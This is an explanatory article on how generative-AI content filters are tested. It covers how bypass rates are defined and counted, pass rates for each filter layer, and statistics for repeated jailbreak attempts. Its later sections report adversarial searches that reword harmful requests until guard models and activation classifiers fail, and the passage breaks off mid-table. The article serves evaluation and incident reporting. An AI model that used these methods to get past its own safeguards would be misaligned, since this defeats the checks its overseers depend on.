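# Measuring how often generative-AI content filters are bypassed, and using the figures in incident reports

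## How generative services filter content and what counts as a bypass

Generative AI services produce text, images, video or audio at a user's request. The companies that run them prohibit some kinds of content, such as sexual images of minors, incitement to violence and deceptive pictures of real people. A content filter is any mechanism that stops a service from delivering prohibited content, whether it acts on the request, the model or the finished output. The large services use several filters, which together make up the service's filter stack, listed in the order they act.

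A bypass occurs when every filter fails and a user who asked for prohibited content receives it. Before releasing a model, companies estimate how often this happens. They publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards. California and the European Union also expect the largest AI developers to report certain incidents. Both kinds of disclosure depend on an exact definition of a bypass, and the easiest way to reach one is to follow a single request through the stack of filters.

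### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a photorealistic picture of a real, named politician taking a bribe. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated September 8, 2026, lists convincing political deepfakes of real people among the images that company policy prohibits.

The first check comes before the request reaches the image model. A language model compares the request with the content policy, and if it finds a violation, the service refuses without generating an image. OpenAI calls this an upstream refusal.

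If the request gets past that check, it enters the image-generation system, where a second model acts as a monitor. OpenAI trained this "safety reasoning model", which handles both text and images, to reason about content policies and the intent behind a prompt. It examines everything that goes into the generation tool, including uploaded pictures. The stack also analyses uploaded pictures and prompts together, since a photo and an editing instruction that each break no rule might produce an edit that does. If the monitor finds a violation, generation stops, which is called input blocking.

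The next filter is the image model itself, which can change what it draws instead of blocking the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" in which the model reasons and uses tools before it produces a picture. OpenAI trained the model in this mode to turn prohibited requests into safe ones, which it calls safe completions, so the user in the example might get an invented official at a desk. On prompts written to provoke violations, 6.7% of the images from thinking mode broke the rules, against 22.0% in instant mode. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes model-level from system-level mitigations. Safe completions are model-level, while OpenAI's monitor is system-level.

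Next, the monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it, and withholds it if it breaks the rules (output blocking). The same model checks both the input and the output, so a blind spot in one check may well recur in the other. Multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent would be a mistake.

The last stage is slower. For biological misuse, OpenAI uses reasoning models and human reviewers to look for patterns in conversations afterwards, and it suspends some of the accounts involved. A suspension reduces future attempts but doesn't remove a picture the user already has, so a count of bypasses should not subtract cases that ended in a suspension.

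The names of these stages have changed less than the systems behind them. In April 2026, for Images 2.0, an upstream refusal came from safety classifiers, models that sort items into categories. By September, for Images 2.5, OpenAI described the same stage as policy checks by a language model, and it had added combined analysis of uploaded pictures and prompts. OpenAI announced the next version on November 4 in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), and its index of safety publications, *Deployment safety*, includes a separate system card for that version. Because a figure measured on the 2.5 stack describes only that stack, a figure for 2.6 should come from the 2.6 card, as should the list of stages.

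### What became of prompt rewriting

In prompt rewriting, a language model rewords the user's request before generation, partly to remove prohibited elements. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists "prompt transformations" as a separate filtering layer alongside four others: refusals by ChatGPT, prompt classifiers, word blocklists and classifiers on the finished image.

The user wrote to GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, and GPT-4 wrote the prompt that the image model received. Much of this rewriting added detail to vague requests to make the pictures more interesting, which had nothing to do with safety. But the same step also removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic words. It specified the appearance of people the user hadn't described, because the image model by default drew mostly young white women. In one of OpenAI's examples,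 a request for LeBron James as a jockey became a request for "a professional basketball player as a jockey".

OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change the meaning of a prompt that broke no rules. Early versions added people to scenes that didn't need them, such as a middle-aged Filipino man and a young woman with freckles in a fantasy about tiny potato kings.

A second weakness of prompt rewriting is that removing a name from the prompt does not reliably keep the person's face out of the picture. The early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew recognisable public figures when nobody had asked for them by name, so OpenAI added refusals, a longer blocklist and a classifier that looked for public figures in the finished image. An evaluator testing whether rewriting worked therefore has to check the picture as well as the reworded prompt.

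Neither of the 2026 cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 lists prompt rewriting as a separate layer. The closest current equivalent is thinking mode's safe-completion training, which does a similar job inside the model. This probably makes the step harder to inspect, because there may be no rewritten prompt to test when the model itself transforms the request. In 2023, OpenAI could run its tests on either the rewritten prompt or the final image.

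### Text and video services

Text services check at the same two points, before and after generation. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure AI Foundry platform, as of November 2025, describes classifiers that examine both the prompt and the completion (the model's answer). They cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade severity as safe, low, medium or high. For certain models, business customers can change the settings separately for prompts and completions. Two companies offering the same model may therefore filter differently, and one may prohibit an answer that the other accepts. Microsoft trained and tested the four text classifiers in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. The model's own training is also part of the filtering. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card for two text models, has a section on safe completions.

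Video gives a filter more to examine. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), when the video generator launched in September 2025, its filters scanned the prompt, the frames of the finished video, a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene. A violation can appear in just one of these, as when harmless pictures accompany prohibited speech. OpenAI also applied the checks more strictly to users who might be under 18, so whether a clip counted as a bypass could depend on who received it.

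### Five outcomes and one bypass

A request that the rules prohibit can end in five ways. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 such requests to an image service.

```
1,000 prohibited requests
├── 600  refused before generation
└── 400  go on towards the image model
    ├── 250  rewritten into something harmless, and delivered
    ├── 110  generated, then blocked by the output check
    ├──  30  not rewritten, but the delivered image is harmless
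    └──  10  prohibited image delivered  =  BYPASS
```

Only the ten at the bottom are bypasses. The 400 requests that got past the first check are not all bypasses, because 390 of them gave the user nothing prohibited. The 110 blocked images don't count either, even though the model produced them. A prohibited request can still lead to a permitted image, as in the group of 30, because the model can misunderstand the request or draw it badly. While building a classifier for DALL·E 3, OpenAI noticed that prompts its software had flagged as unsafe could still yield safe images. A person or model, called the judge, has to decide which delivered images are prohibited, so the split between the 30 and the 10 is only as accurate as the judge's decisions.

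Published results rarely show all five branches. For Images 2.5, OpenAI sorts its test prompts into three groups: a safe image generated, an unsafe generation blocked, and an unsafe generation presented, which corresponds to a bypass. The first group pools the 250 and the 30, so a reader cannot tell whether a model steers away from violations or is bad at drawing them. The DALL·E 3 card splits its results differently. Of 500 prompts likely to produce public figures, ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image component refused 29.0%, about 0.7% produced a public figure, and the rest produced harmless images. Since 0.7% of 500 is 3.5 prompts, OpenAI either rounded loosely or counted something other than prompts.

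A service may also refuse a request that the rules allow, such as a history teacher's request for a picture of a battlefield. This error is called over-refusal. It is not a bypass, because nothing prohibited reaches anyone. It needs its own measurement because a change that reduces bypasses can increase over-refusal, and a service that refused every request would have no bypasses. For its video model Sora 2, OpenAI scored the two errors separately in six categories of content. Self-harm had the best score for blocking unsafe videos (99.70%) and the worst for letting harmless ones through (94.60%).

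Besides over-refusing harmless requests, a service can answer them with prohibited content. Early versions of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced suggestive images, most noticeably of women, in response to innocent prompts. Such cases are not bypasses, because the requests broke no rule, but they belong in any count of prohibited outputs because the user still received a prohibited image.

Adding 99,000 permitted requests to the 1,000 above will show how the basic measures differ. If the service wrongly refuses or blocks 1,980 of them and answers five others with a prohibited image, it has rejected 2,690 requests in all (600 + 110 + 1,980) and delivered 97,310 images, of which 15 break the rules.

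| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | Bypasses divided by a stated number of prohibited requests or attempts | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |
| Layer pass rate, first check | Share of the prohibited items reaching a filter that the filter lets through | 400 / 1,000 = 40% |
| Over-refusal rate | Share of permitted requests that the service wrongly refuses or blocks | 1,980 / 99,000 = 2% |
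| Rejection share | Share of all requests in live use that the service refuses or blocks | 2,690 / 100,000 = 2.69% |
| Violation prevalence | Share of delivered outputs that break the rules | 15 / 97,310 = 0.015% |

All five figures describe the same service over the same period, yet the largest is more than 2,500 times the smallest. A headline such as "filters fail in 1% of cases" could refer to almost any of them. The rejection share is especially easy to misread as a sign that the filters are catching misuse, because nearly three quarters of the rejected requests in this example were harmless.

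### A single event and a rate

Incident reporting means telling an authority, and sometimes the public, about a particular event in which a product failed or did harm. A typical report covers what happened, when, who was harmed and how the company responded. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides the work on a "critical safety incident" into detection and triage, then investigation, mitigation and response, and finally external reporting. OpenAI ties the framework to California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The risks it covers include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, so a single gory image that got past a filter would be unlikely to qualify. Laws differ on which incidents are serious enough that a company must report them.

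An incident report describes one case in detail but has no denominator, so the same report could come from a service that fails once a year or one that fails every minute but has detected only one failure. A bypass rate measures how often bypasses occur in a stated population, but not who was hurt or how badly. Ten bypasses in a thousand requests might be ten cartoon brawls or ten fake nude pictures of a schoolgirl.

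According to OpenAI, people now create 4 billion images a week with its tools. If one delivered image in a million broke the rules, that would be 4,000 prohibited images a week, far too many for an authority to study one by one. A regulator cannot calculate the actual number by multiplying 4 billion by a bypass rate from a system card, because OpenAI measures those rates on prompts designed to provoke violations and warns that they do not reflect ordinary traffic. Some incidents also involve no bypass. For example, a picture of a burning building may break no rule when the service delivers it, but cause a panic later when someone posts it with a false caption.

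## Defining a bypass rate

A bypass rate is a fraction, and whoever publishes one has to choose its numerator and denominator, how hard the tester may try, and which version of the service to test. These choices can change the result more than a real improvement in the filters would. OpenAI's April 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 illustrates this well because the company published its counts as well as its percentages.

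### Three rates from one test

OpenAI ran the same set of prompts, written to provoke violations, in instant mode and thinking mode. In instant mode, the prompts produced 3,112 images, and an automated judge classified 685 of them as violations. OpenAI then checked which of the 685 its filters would have stopped, and found that 27 would have reached the user.

| Question | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
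|---|---|---|
| How often does the model draw a prohibited image? | 685 / 3,112 = 22.0% | 464 / 6,944 = 6.7% |
| How often do the filters miss a prohibited image? | 27 / 685 = 3.9% | 58 / 464 = 12.5% |
| How often does an attempt end in a bypass? | 27 / 3,112 = 0.87% | 58 / 6,944 = 0.84% |

All three questions are reasonable, but they lead to different comparisons of the two modes. In thinking mode, the model draws prohibited images about a third as often, but the filters miss about three times as large a share of them, so users would end up with prohibited images about equally often in either mode. Only the last calculation gives a bypass rate. The higher miss rate in thinking mode probably doesn't reflect a fault in the filters, since the violations that remain after safe completions may be the less obvious ones.

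In thinking mode, the first run produced so few violations that OpenAI reran the same 3,112 prompts until it had 6,944 images. The 0.84% is therefore a share of images. The share of prompts that led to a missed image could be as high as 1.9% (58 / 3,112), if each missed image came from a different prompt.

Readers can't tell from a label such as "bypass rate" how a figure was calculated. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test of cultural blind spots in the filtering of generated images, uses the term for the share of prompts that get past a prompt filter, an image filter or both. For its culture-specific prompts, the bypass rate for both filters averages 96.3% across five image models. OpenAI's 0.87% isn't comparable because it counts prohibited images identified by a judge, rather than prompts that get past filters.

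### What a rate is an estimate of

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain when two attack success rates, as research papers usually call bypass rates, can be compared. They use ideas from statistics and from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure vague concepts such as democracy. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of an exact quantity, the estimand, and compare rates only as evidence about estimands.

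Three components define the estimand. The success criterion settles which responses count as prohibited, as an expert who applied the rules perfectly would decide. The distribution of goals is the population of prohibited requests that the test prompts are meant to represent. A goal is what the requester is after, such as a forged picture of a politician, however many wordings they try. The conditions cover the tester's constraints, resources and information. For a single attempt at each goal, the estimand is

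α = P[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D

where P is a prompt, D the distribution of goals, L(P) the service's response, and s the success criterion, which equals 1 for a prohibited response and 0 otherwise. No tester can observe s or D directly. In practice a judge stands in for s and a finite list of prompts for D, and both substitutions can go wrong.

Chouldechova and colleagues derive two requirements from this, which together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing. For example, a drug is not shown to be superior because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the standard treatment. Measurement validity means that each rate is a sound estimate of its own estimand. This requirement is violated if the judge makes more mistakes on one company's outputs than on another's, or if the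 prompts are badly chosen. Collecting more data narrows the margin of error but does not fix a violation of either requirement.

Precision alone isn't enough either. A tester could define a violation as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it almost perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety. The framework's scope also has acknowledged limits. People probing a system for unknown kinds of failure may not need a rate, because they are looking for one good example.

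### Which content and which requests

The success criterion needs a dated, written rule. OpenAI has changed its usage policy several times, so when Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an older study, they had to judge it against the version probably in force at the time. Company rules can also be broader than the law. For example, OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5 included religious satire, which is lawful in many countries. A regulator concerned only with illegal content would have to remove such prompts from the denominator and any resulting images from the numerator.

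In the older study, by Junjie Chu and colleagues (2024), the prompts and rules often didn't match. The study used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten for each of 16 categories taken from companies' usage policies. Even when the prompts weren't disguised, the reported success rates ran from 31% to 52% depending on the model, and in some categories from 80% to 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many asked for nothing prohibited. Under adult content, one asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked how adult websites' paid subscriptions work.

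They then reviewed all ten prompts on political activities. Complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one prompt; seven were borderline and two were clearly permitted. Many asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material for particular groups of voters, and a model could answer "yes, tell me more" without writing any. Meta's Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. A model that refused only that prompt would score 90% for political violations without clearly breaching the policy. A tedious but simple remedy is to check before the test that a full answer to each prompt would break the rule.

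The rate also depends on the mix of categories in the test set. For Sunburst, one of the two models in Images 2.5, OpenAI found that 0.36% of the hate prompts and 2.86% of the prompts about wrongdoing ended in an unsafe image. With no change to the service, the overall rate would be 1.61% on a test set split evenly between the two categories and 0.61% on one with nine hate prompts for every prompt about wrongdoing.

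Sunburst's bypass rates don't show that it is weaker on wrongdoing than on hate, because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts. As Chouldechova and colleagues put it, testers may be giving a system a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If testers draw the prompts for each category from what people actually ask, the comparison shows where the service fails more often in ordinary use, though still not where it is inherently weaker.

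### Attempts, images, prompts, conversations and users

One prompt can produce several images, so a tester has to decide whether to count unsafe images or the prompts that produced them. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) generates ten images for each of 4,703 prompts, 47,030 in all, and reports both the share of images that are unsafe and the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image. If 4,703 of the images were unsafe, the rate per image would be 10%. The rate per prompt would be 100% if every prompt produced one of them, but about 10% if they all came from 471 prompts, the fewest possible at ten images each.

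A similar problem arises when some prompts get more attempts than others. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, distinguishes a pooled rate, which divides all successes by all attempts, from a case-weighted rate, which averages the rates of the individual cases. If one prompt has 2 successes in 100 attempts and another has 5 in 10, the pooled rate is 7 / 110, or 6.4%, while the case-weighted rate is the average of 2% and 50%, or 26%. A tester who keeps trying until something works will spend most of the attempts on the hardest prompts, which lowers the pooled rate.

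For text services, the unit may be a whole conversation. If a user gets a prohibited answer with the twentieth message, the rate is 5% per message and 100% per conversation. *Cortex* treats a series of steps that respond to one another as one trial with a fixed budget, which seems right, because the first nineteen messages were preparation for the twentieth. When OpenAI released its text model GPT-5 in 2025, it added a harder test set of many-turn conversations representative of live use and announced that it would soon stop publishing results on the older standard set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static and multi-turn tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from the technology company Cisco, found that single-turn and multi-turn tests ranked the same models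 differently.

A rate per user is the share of people who received prohibited content at least once in a given period. Suppose 1,000 people make 5,000 prohibited attempts in a month and 50 of the attempts succeed, a rate of 1% per attempt. The rate per user is 5% if 50 people succeeded once each, but 0.1% if one person succeeded 50 times. It also depends on the population chosen. If the service has a million users, most of whom never tried, dividing the 50 successful people by all of them gives 0.005%. Most companies will be counting accounts rather than people, and one person can have several accounts.

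### One attempt or many

A one-shot rate gives each prompt a single attempt. A best-of-k rate gives it k attempts and counts the prompt as a success if at least one of them works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Attempts (k) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
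|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one bypass passes one half at the 69th attempt. A filter that stops 99 in 100 prohibited requests would therefore probably let at least one through if someone made 100 attempts.

Researchers have sometimes compared one-shot and best-of-k rates as if they measured the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one case, in which Huang and colleagues (2023) reported a bypass rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, and the 31% from a single response. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success per try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 392 tries is 98%.

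To find out how much repetition alone contributes, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 100 prompts on two of Meta's older Llama 2 chat models. They used the original 49 settings, most of which varied the randomness of the model's answers, and collected 49 responses per prompt at each setting. For the larger model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest levels of randomness, while the best-of-49 rate rose as randomness increased.

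The best-of-49 rate can rise while the one-shot average stays flat because more randomness lowered the success probability of many prompts but raised others slightly above zero. In a hypothetical set of two prompts, if one succeeds 40% of the time and the other never does, the one-shot average is 20% and the best-of-49 rate is 50%. If they instead succeed 30% and 10% of the time, the average is still 20%, but both will almost certainly succeed at least once in 49 attempts, so the best-of-49 rate is close to 100%.

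In another run, Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 prompts from Chu's study and put each one, unaltered, to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times at high randomness. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. Chu and colleagues, using a different judge, had reported 31% for the same prompts on one attempt and 88% for the most effective of 17 elaborate methods. Repetition alone may therefore account for much of the elaborate methods' apparent success. The prompts include the questions about dating apps, however, so the 83% does not measure danger.

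### Why the formula misleads in practice

The formula assumes that every prompt has the same p, and real prompts differ a great deal. Consider three services that all have a one-shot rate of 1%:

- If every prompt succeeds 1% of the time, 63% of prompts succeed within 100 attempts.
- If a tenth of the prompts succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do, the figure is 10%.
- If one prompt in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, it stays at 1%.

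If repeated attempts at the same prompt are independent, a one-shot bypass rate of 1% gives a best-of-100 rate of at most 63%. The best-of-100 rate is lower if some prompts are more likely than others to bypass the filter, but the one-shot rate alone is not enough to determine how much lower.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, changing the level of randomness and the random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different decisions on different runs, such as a refusal on one and compliance on another. Requests for copyrighted material were by far the least stable, with fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreeing on 89% of them. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was that unstable. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the overall decision 92.5% of the time. Some of the differences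 come from the judge rather than the model, and a large commercial service with several filters may well behave more consistently.

A tester who has recorded many attempts on each prompt can estimate a best-of-k rate without assuming that all prompts share the same p. Suppose one prompt succeeded once in 50 attempts. The chance that a random ten of those attempts include the success is 10 / 50, so the best-of-10 estimate for that prompt is 20%. For c successes in n attempts, the formula is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The tester then averages the estimates over all prompts. According to *Cortex*, the estimate is unbiased if the attempts on each prompt are independent and have a constant probability of success.

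Going beyond the number of recorded attempts takes a model of how p varies. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of prompts still holding out after N attempts then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α). This α is a different quantity from the estimand above, and it is small when many prompts have success probabilities close to zero. If 40% of prompts have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is

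1 − 0.60 × (100 / 1,000)^0.4 = 76%

In tests by Feng and colleagues, predictions of the bypass rate after 1,000 attempts, based on only 100, were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. The share of prompts not yet bypassed falls much more slowly than it would if all prompts had the same p, in which case it would shrink exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines the same kind of slow decline, called a power law, which earlier researchers had found for mathematics and coding problems as well as harmful prompts. Feng and colleagues caution that α is specific to the set of prompts, method, model and judge used to estimate it, so it should not be applied to another service.

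The other weak assumption is that attempts are independent. A filter will often return the same result for the same text, so repeating a request may gain nothing. A company may also suspend an account after a run of refusals. If p is 1% and the company suspends the account after 20 attempts, the user's chance of success is 18%, down from 63% for 100 attempts, although the rate per attempt is unchanged. But a determined user learns from each refusal and rewords the request, which may give later attempts a much higher p than the first and raise the chance of success over 100 attempts above 63%.

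### Effort, version and settings

The tester's effort belongs in the definition because it can reverse the ranking of two methods. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one method had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but a higher one by the 15th. Besides the number of attempts, it matters whether testers may reword a request after a refusal, how long they have, how skilled they are, and whether they know how the filters work.

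The settings used in testing need the same care. In its notes on the August updates to GPT-5.6, a text model, OpenAI says it runs all safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, to cover the vast majority of usage, and capability tests at the highest. This policy is sensible, but the published safety figures may not apply at higher settings.

Even a precise product name may not identify a single result. In September 2026, OpenAI used Images 2.0 as the baseline for its test of Images 2.5, and 1.64% of the baseline's prompts ended in an unsafe image, nearly twice the 0.87% from April. The prompts, the judge or the filters may have changed in between, and the two system cards don't contain enough detail to tell which. "The rate for Images 2.5" is ambiguous too, because the same test gave 1.09% for one Images 2.5 model, Sunburst, and 1.41% for the other, Flare. The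 model names alone are also ambiguous, since OpenAI uses them again for Images 2.6.

### A definition sheet

A published bypass rate should come with an entry for every field below. The right-hand column gives the entries for OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0 in instant mode and notes where information is missing. Few companies publish as much as OpenAI did for this test, but an outsider would still struggle to repeat it.

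| Field | What to state | Images 2.0, instant mode |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Text and date of the rules; categories tested | OpenAI's own policies, all the safety categories it tracks; no policy date |
| Bypass | Exactly what counts as a success, including partial answers | A violating image that neither the prompt check nor the image check would have caught |
| Judge | Who decides, by what procedure, with what error rate | An automated grader, consensus of ten judgements; no error rate |
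| Requests | Source, number and mix of prompts; whether anyone checked them against the rules | 3,112 prompts designed to provoke violations; no breakdown by category |
| Unit | Attempt, image, prompt, conversation or account | Image, one per prompt |
| Counting | One-shot or best-of-k; how to weight unequal numbers of attempts | One-shot |
| Effort | Attempts, time and skill; whether testers may adapt after a refusal | Automated run; no account of how OpenAI developed the prompts |
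| Access | Ordinary account, developer interface or inside knowledge | Internal test by the company |
| Version | Model and filters, with the dates of the test | ChatGPT Images 2.0, card of April 21, 2026; no filter version or test dates |
| Settings | Mode, reasoning level, randomness, language, region, user's age group | Instant mode; nothing on the rest |
| Filters | Which ones were active, and which the test left out | Prompt and image checks; nothing on account suspensions |
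| Exclusions | Errors, timeouts and undecided cases, and how they affect the count | No mention |
| Result | Both raw counts as well as the percentage | 27 / 3,112 = 0.87% |
| Uncertainty | An interval and the method behind it | None |

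## Measuring each filter, the prompt rewriter and the whole system

The bypass rate for the whole service measures how often the service fails, but doesn't show which filter to repair, so testers also measure each filter's layer pass rate. This is the share of prohibited items reaching a filter that it lets through. Every filter after the first receives only the items that earlier filters missed, which are likely to be harder to recognise than a random sample of prohibited items. A filter's pass rate therefore depends partly on its position in the stack.

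### Pass rates along the stack

In the invented example of 1,000 prohibited requests, ten ended in a bypass. The same counts give a pass rate for each stage:

| Stage | Arriving | Leaving | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 1,000 prohibited requests | 400 requests | 40% |
| Rewriting and generation | 400 requests | 120 prohibited images | 30% |
| Output check | 120 prohibited images | 10 images | 8.3% |

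Multiplying the three rates gives 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.083 = 1%, the bypass rate. This calculation is exact and doesn't assume that the stages are independent, because each rate is conditional on what happened earlier:

P(bypass) = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2, given pass 1) × P(pass 3, given pass 1 and 2)

The calculation goes wrong when the rates come from separate tests. Suppose the company measured its output check on a standard collection of prohibited images and found that 4% got through. Multiplying the rates would then give 0.48%, about half the true rate. The standard collection contains many obvious images that the earlier stages would have stopped, so it makes the output check look better than it is on the images that actually reach it.

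Testers can avoid this by having the filters record their decisions without acting on them. Every request then produces an image, and the tester knows what each filter would have done. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 contains enough detail to reconstruct such a comparison. For each of the 685 violating images from instant mode, OpenAI worked out whether the prompt check and the image check would have caught it. The card gives the totals and the right-hand counts of 60 and 27, and the other counts come from subtraction.

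| | Image check caught it | Image check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check caught it | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt check missed it | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

On its own, the image check missed 87 of 685 images, or 12.7%. In live use the prompt check acts first, which would leave 156 images, and the image check missed 27 of those, or 17.3%. The combined miss rate is therefore the prompt check's pass rate of 22.8% multiplied by 17.3%, not 12.7%, so both checks missed 3.9% of violating images.

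The same counts show how much each check contributes. Without the prompt check, 87 violating images would have reached users instead of 27. Without the image check, 156 would have. The prompt check caught 77.2% of the violating images, but the image check would have caught most of those anyway, so the prompt check added only 8.8 percentage points to the total share caught. In thinking mode it caught a smaller share (47.8%) but added slightly more (10.6 points). The added share is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether a filter is worth its cost.

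### When two filters miss the same items

If both filters examine the same items, and they let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the prohibited ones, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two filters' results. It is 0 if a miss by one filter is no guide to a miss by the other, and 1 if they always miss the same items. The formula is an identity, meaning that it holds for any two filters. It follows from the definition of correlation, which is the covariance, here the share getting past both minus p₁p₂, divided by the two standard deviations.

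When each filter lets through 10%, the square root is 0.09 and the correlation makes a large difference:

| ρ | Gets past both filters | Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At ρ = 0.5, adding the second filter still cuts the rate from 10% to 5.5%. But a company that assumed the filters fail independently would publish 1%, less than a fifth of the true figure.

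In the Images 2.0 counts, ρ is about 0.08 in instant mode and 0.02 in thinking mode. If the two checks missed images independently, we would expect 20 images to get past both in instant mode and 56 in thinking mode. The actual counts were 27 and 58. A larger overlap would not have been surprising, since the same model runs both checks. The low correlations are reassuring, but they come from a fixed list of prompts, and a user who keeps rewording a request may find the cases that both checks miss.

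Some content may also get past both filters for the same reason. *CuRSE-Bench* contains 10,709 prompts for scenes that look ordinary in most of the world but carry an insulting, political or religious meaning in one of six regions. Student researchers first selected the prompts they judged harmful, and at least one native speaker from the region then reviewed each of those. An average of 96.3% of these prompts got past both filters, so each filter alone must have let through at least that share, and the second stopped at most 3.7% of what the first had missed.

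On a scale from 0 to 10, an automated judge with no cultural instructions scored these prompts 0.82 points lower than judges given background on the region concerned. The two kinds of judge roughly agreed on 2,648 control prompts, whose harm is obvious without local knowledge, so a test set made up mostly of such prompts would miss the problem. The 96.3% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic, because the benchmark's prompts were written to look harmless to outsiders.

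The correlation alone would not show this weakness either. If two independent filters each let through 98% of the prompts, together they would let through 96.0%. So ρ could be close to zero even though both filters were nearly useless. Anyone reporting a correlation should therefore report the two pass rates with it.

### An experiment with seven safeguards

The identity assumes that both filters examine the same text. In live use, an early filter may alter what a later one receives, and a determined user adapts the wording to the filters in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, therefore define three separate estimands for a set of safeguards:

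- *Behaviour-level co-vulnerability.* Testers attack each safeguard separately, with wording adapted to it, and check whether the same prohibited requests succeed against both.
- *Prompt-level co-failure.* Both safeguards receive identical text. This is the quantity in the identity.
- *Assembled-stack residual.* Testers attack the complete stack and count how often they succeed.

A company needs the last of these, and neither of the others can replace it. For example, two filters might both be vulnerable on every request, but each only to wordings that the other would catch. Co-vulnerability would then be high, but prompt-level co-failure would be low.

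Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three on a stack of seven safeguards for text models. Two of the safeguards look for unusual text, two are classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and one is a separate guard model that classifies prompts and answers. The other two are an instruction that encourages refusals and a component that runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt through the model and takes a vote. They set each adjustable threshold to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions.

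They then ran an automated search for wordings that would get 100 harmful requests answered, and repeated it three times. The search took account of the safeguard. They mainly targeted Vicuna 7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training, because failures have to be fairly common to measure whether they coincide. They repeated the work on Llama 2 7B Chat, which refuses much more readily.

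With no safeguards, the search succeeded against Vicuna in 74% of attempts. The guard model reduced this to 3% and the voting component to 65%. The other five safeguards made no detectable difference. A second automated method succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort, so the 3% figure applies only to the first search.

The block rates vary just as much with the prompts. One of the filters for unusual text blocked every prompt of one adversarial type and none of another. A classifier of internal activity blocked 89% of harmful requests in plain form and none after the search reworded them. A layer pass rate therefore needs to come with a description of the prompts used to measure it.

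#### Correlation without a common weakness

Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model, behaviour-level correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65. These figures are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same search repeatedly against the unprotected model, the average correlation between runs was 0.62. No pair exceeded that average by more than 0.026, which is far too little to distinguish from chance.

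Much of the correlation arises because some harmful requests are more likely than others to be answered, whichever safeguard is used. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation on Vicuna and 34% on Llama 2. The safeguards are not independent, but the experiment gives no good evidence that particular pairs share a defect.

The prompt-level results can be misleading in another way. On 800 shared prompts, two safeguards had a perfect correlation of 1.00 because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on the model's own answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including a run with no safeguards, which exposes filters that do nothing.

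#### Separate tests against the assembled stack

With the guard model in place, so little got past the seven safeguards that the pass rate measured for the whole stack (2.3%) and the rate predicted from separate tests (1.7%) were too close to tell apart. The comparison is more informative without the guard model. The first row below is the product of the published pass rates, and the other rows are results from Alotaibi and Ahmed.

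| Estimate for six safeguards on Vicuna | Share getting through |
|---|---|
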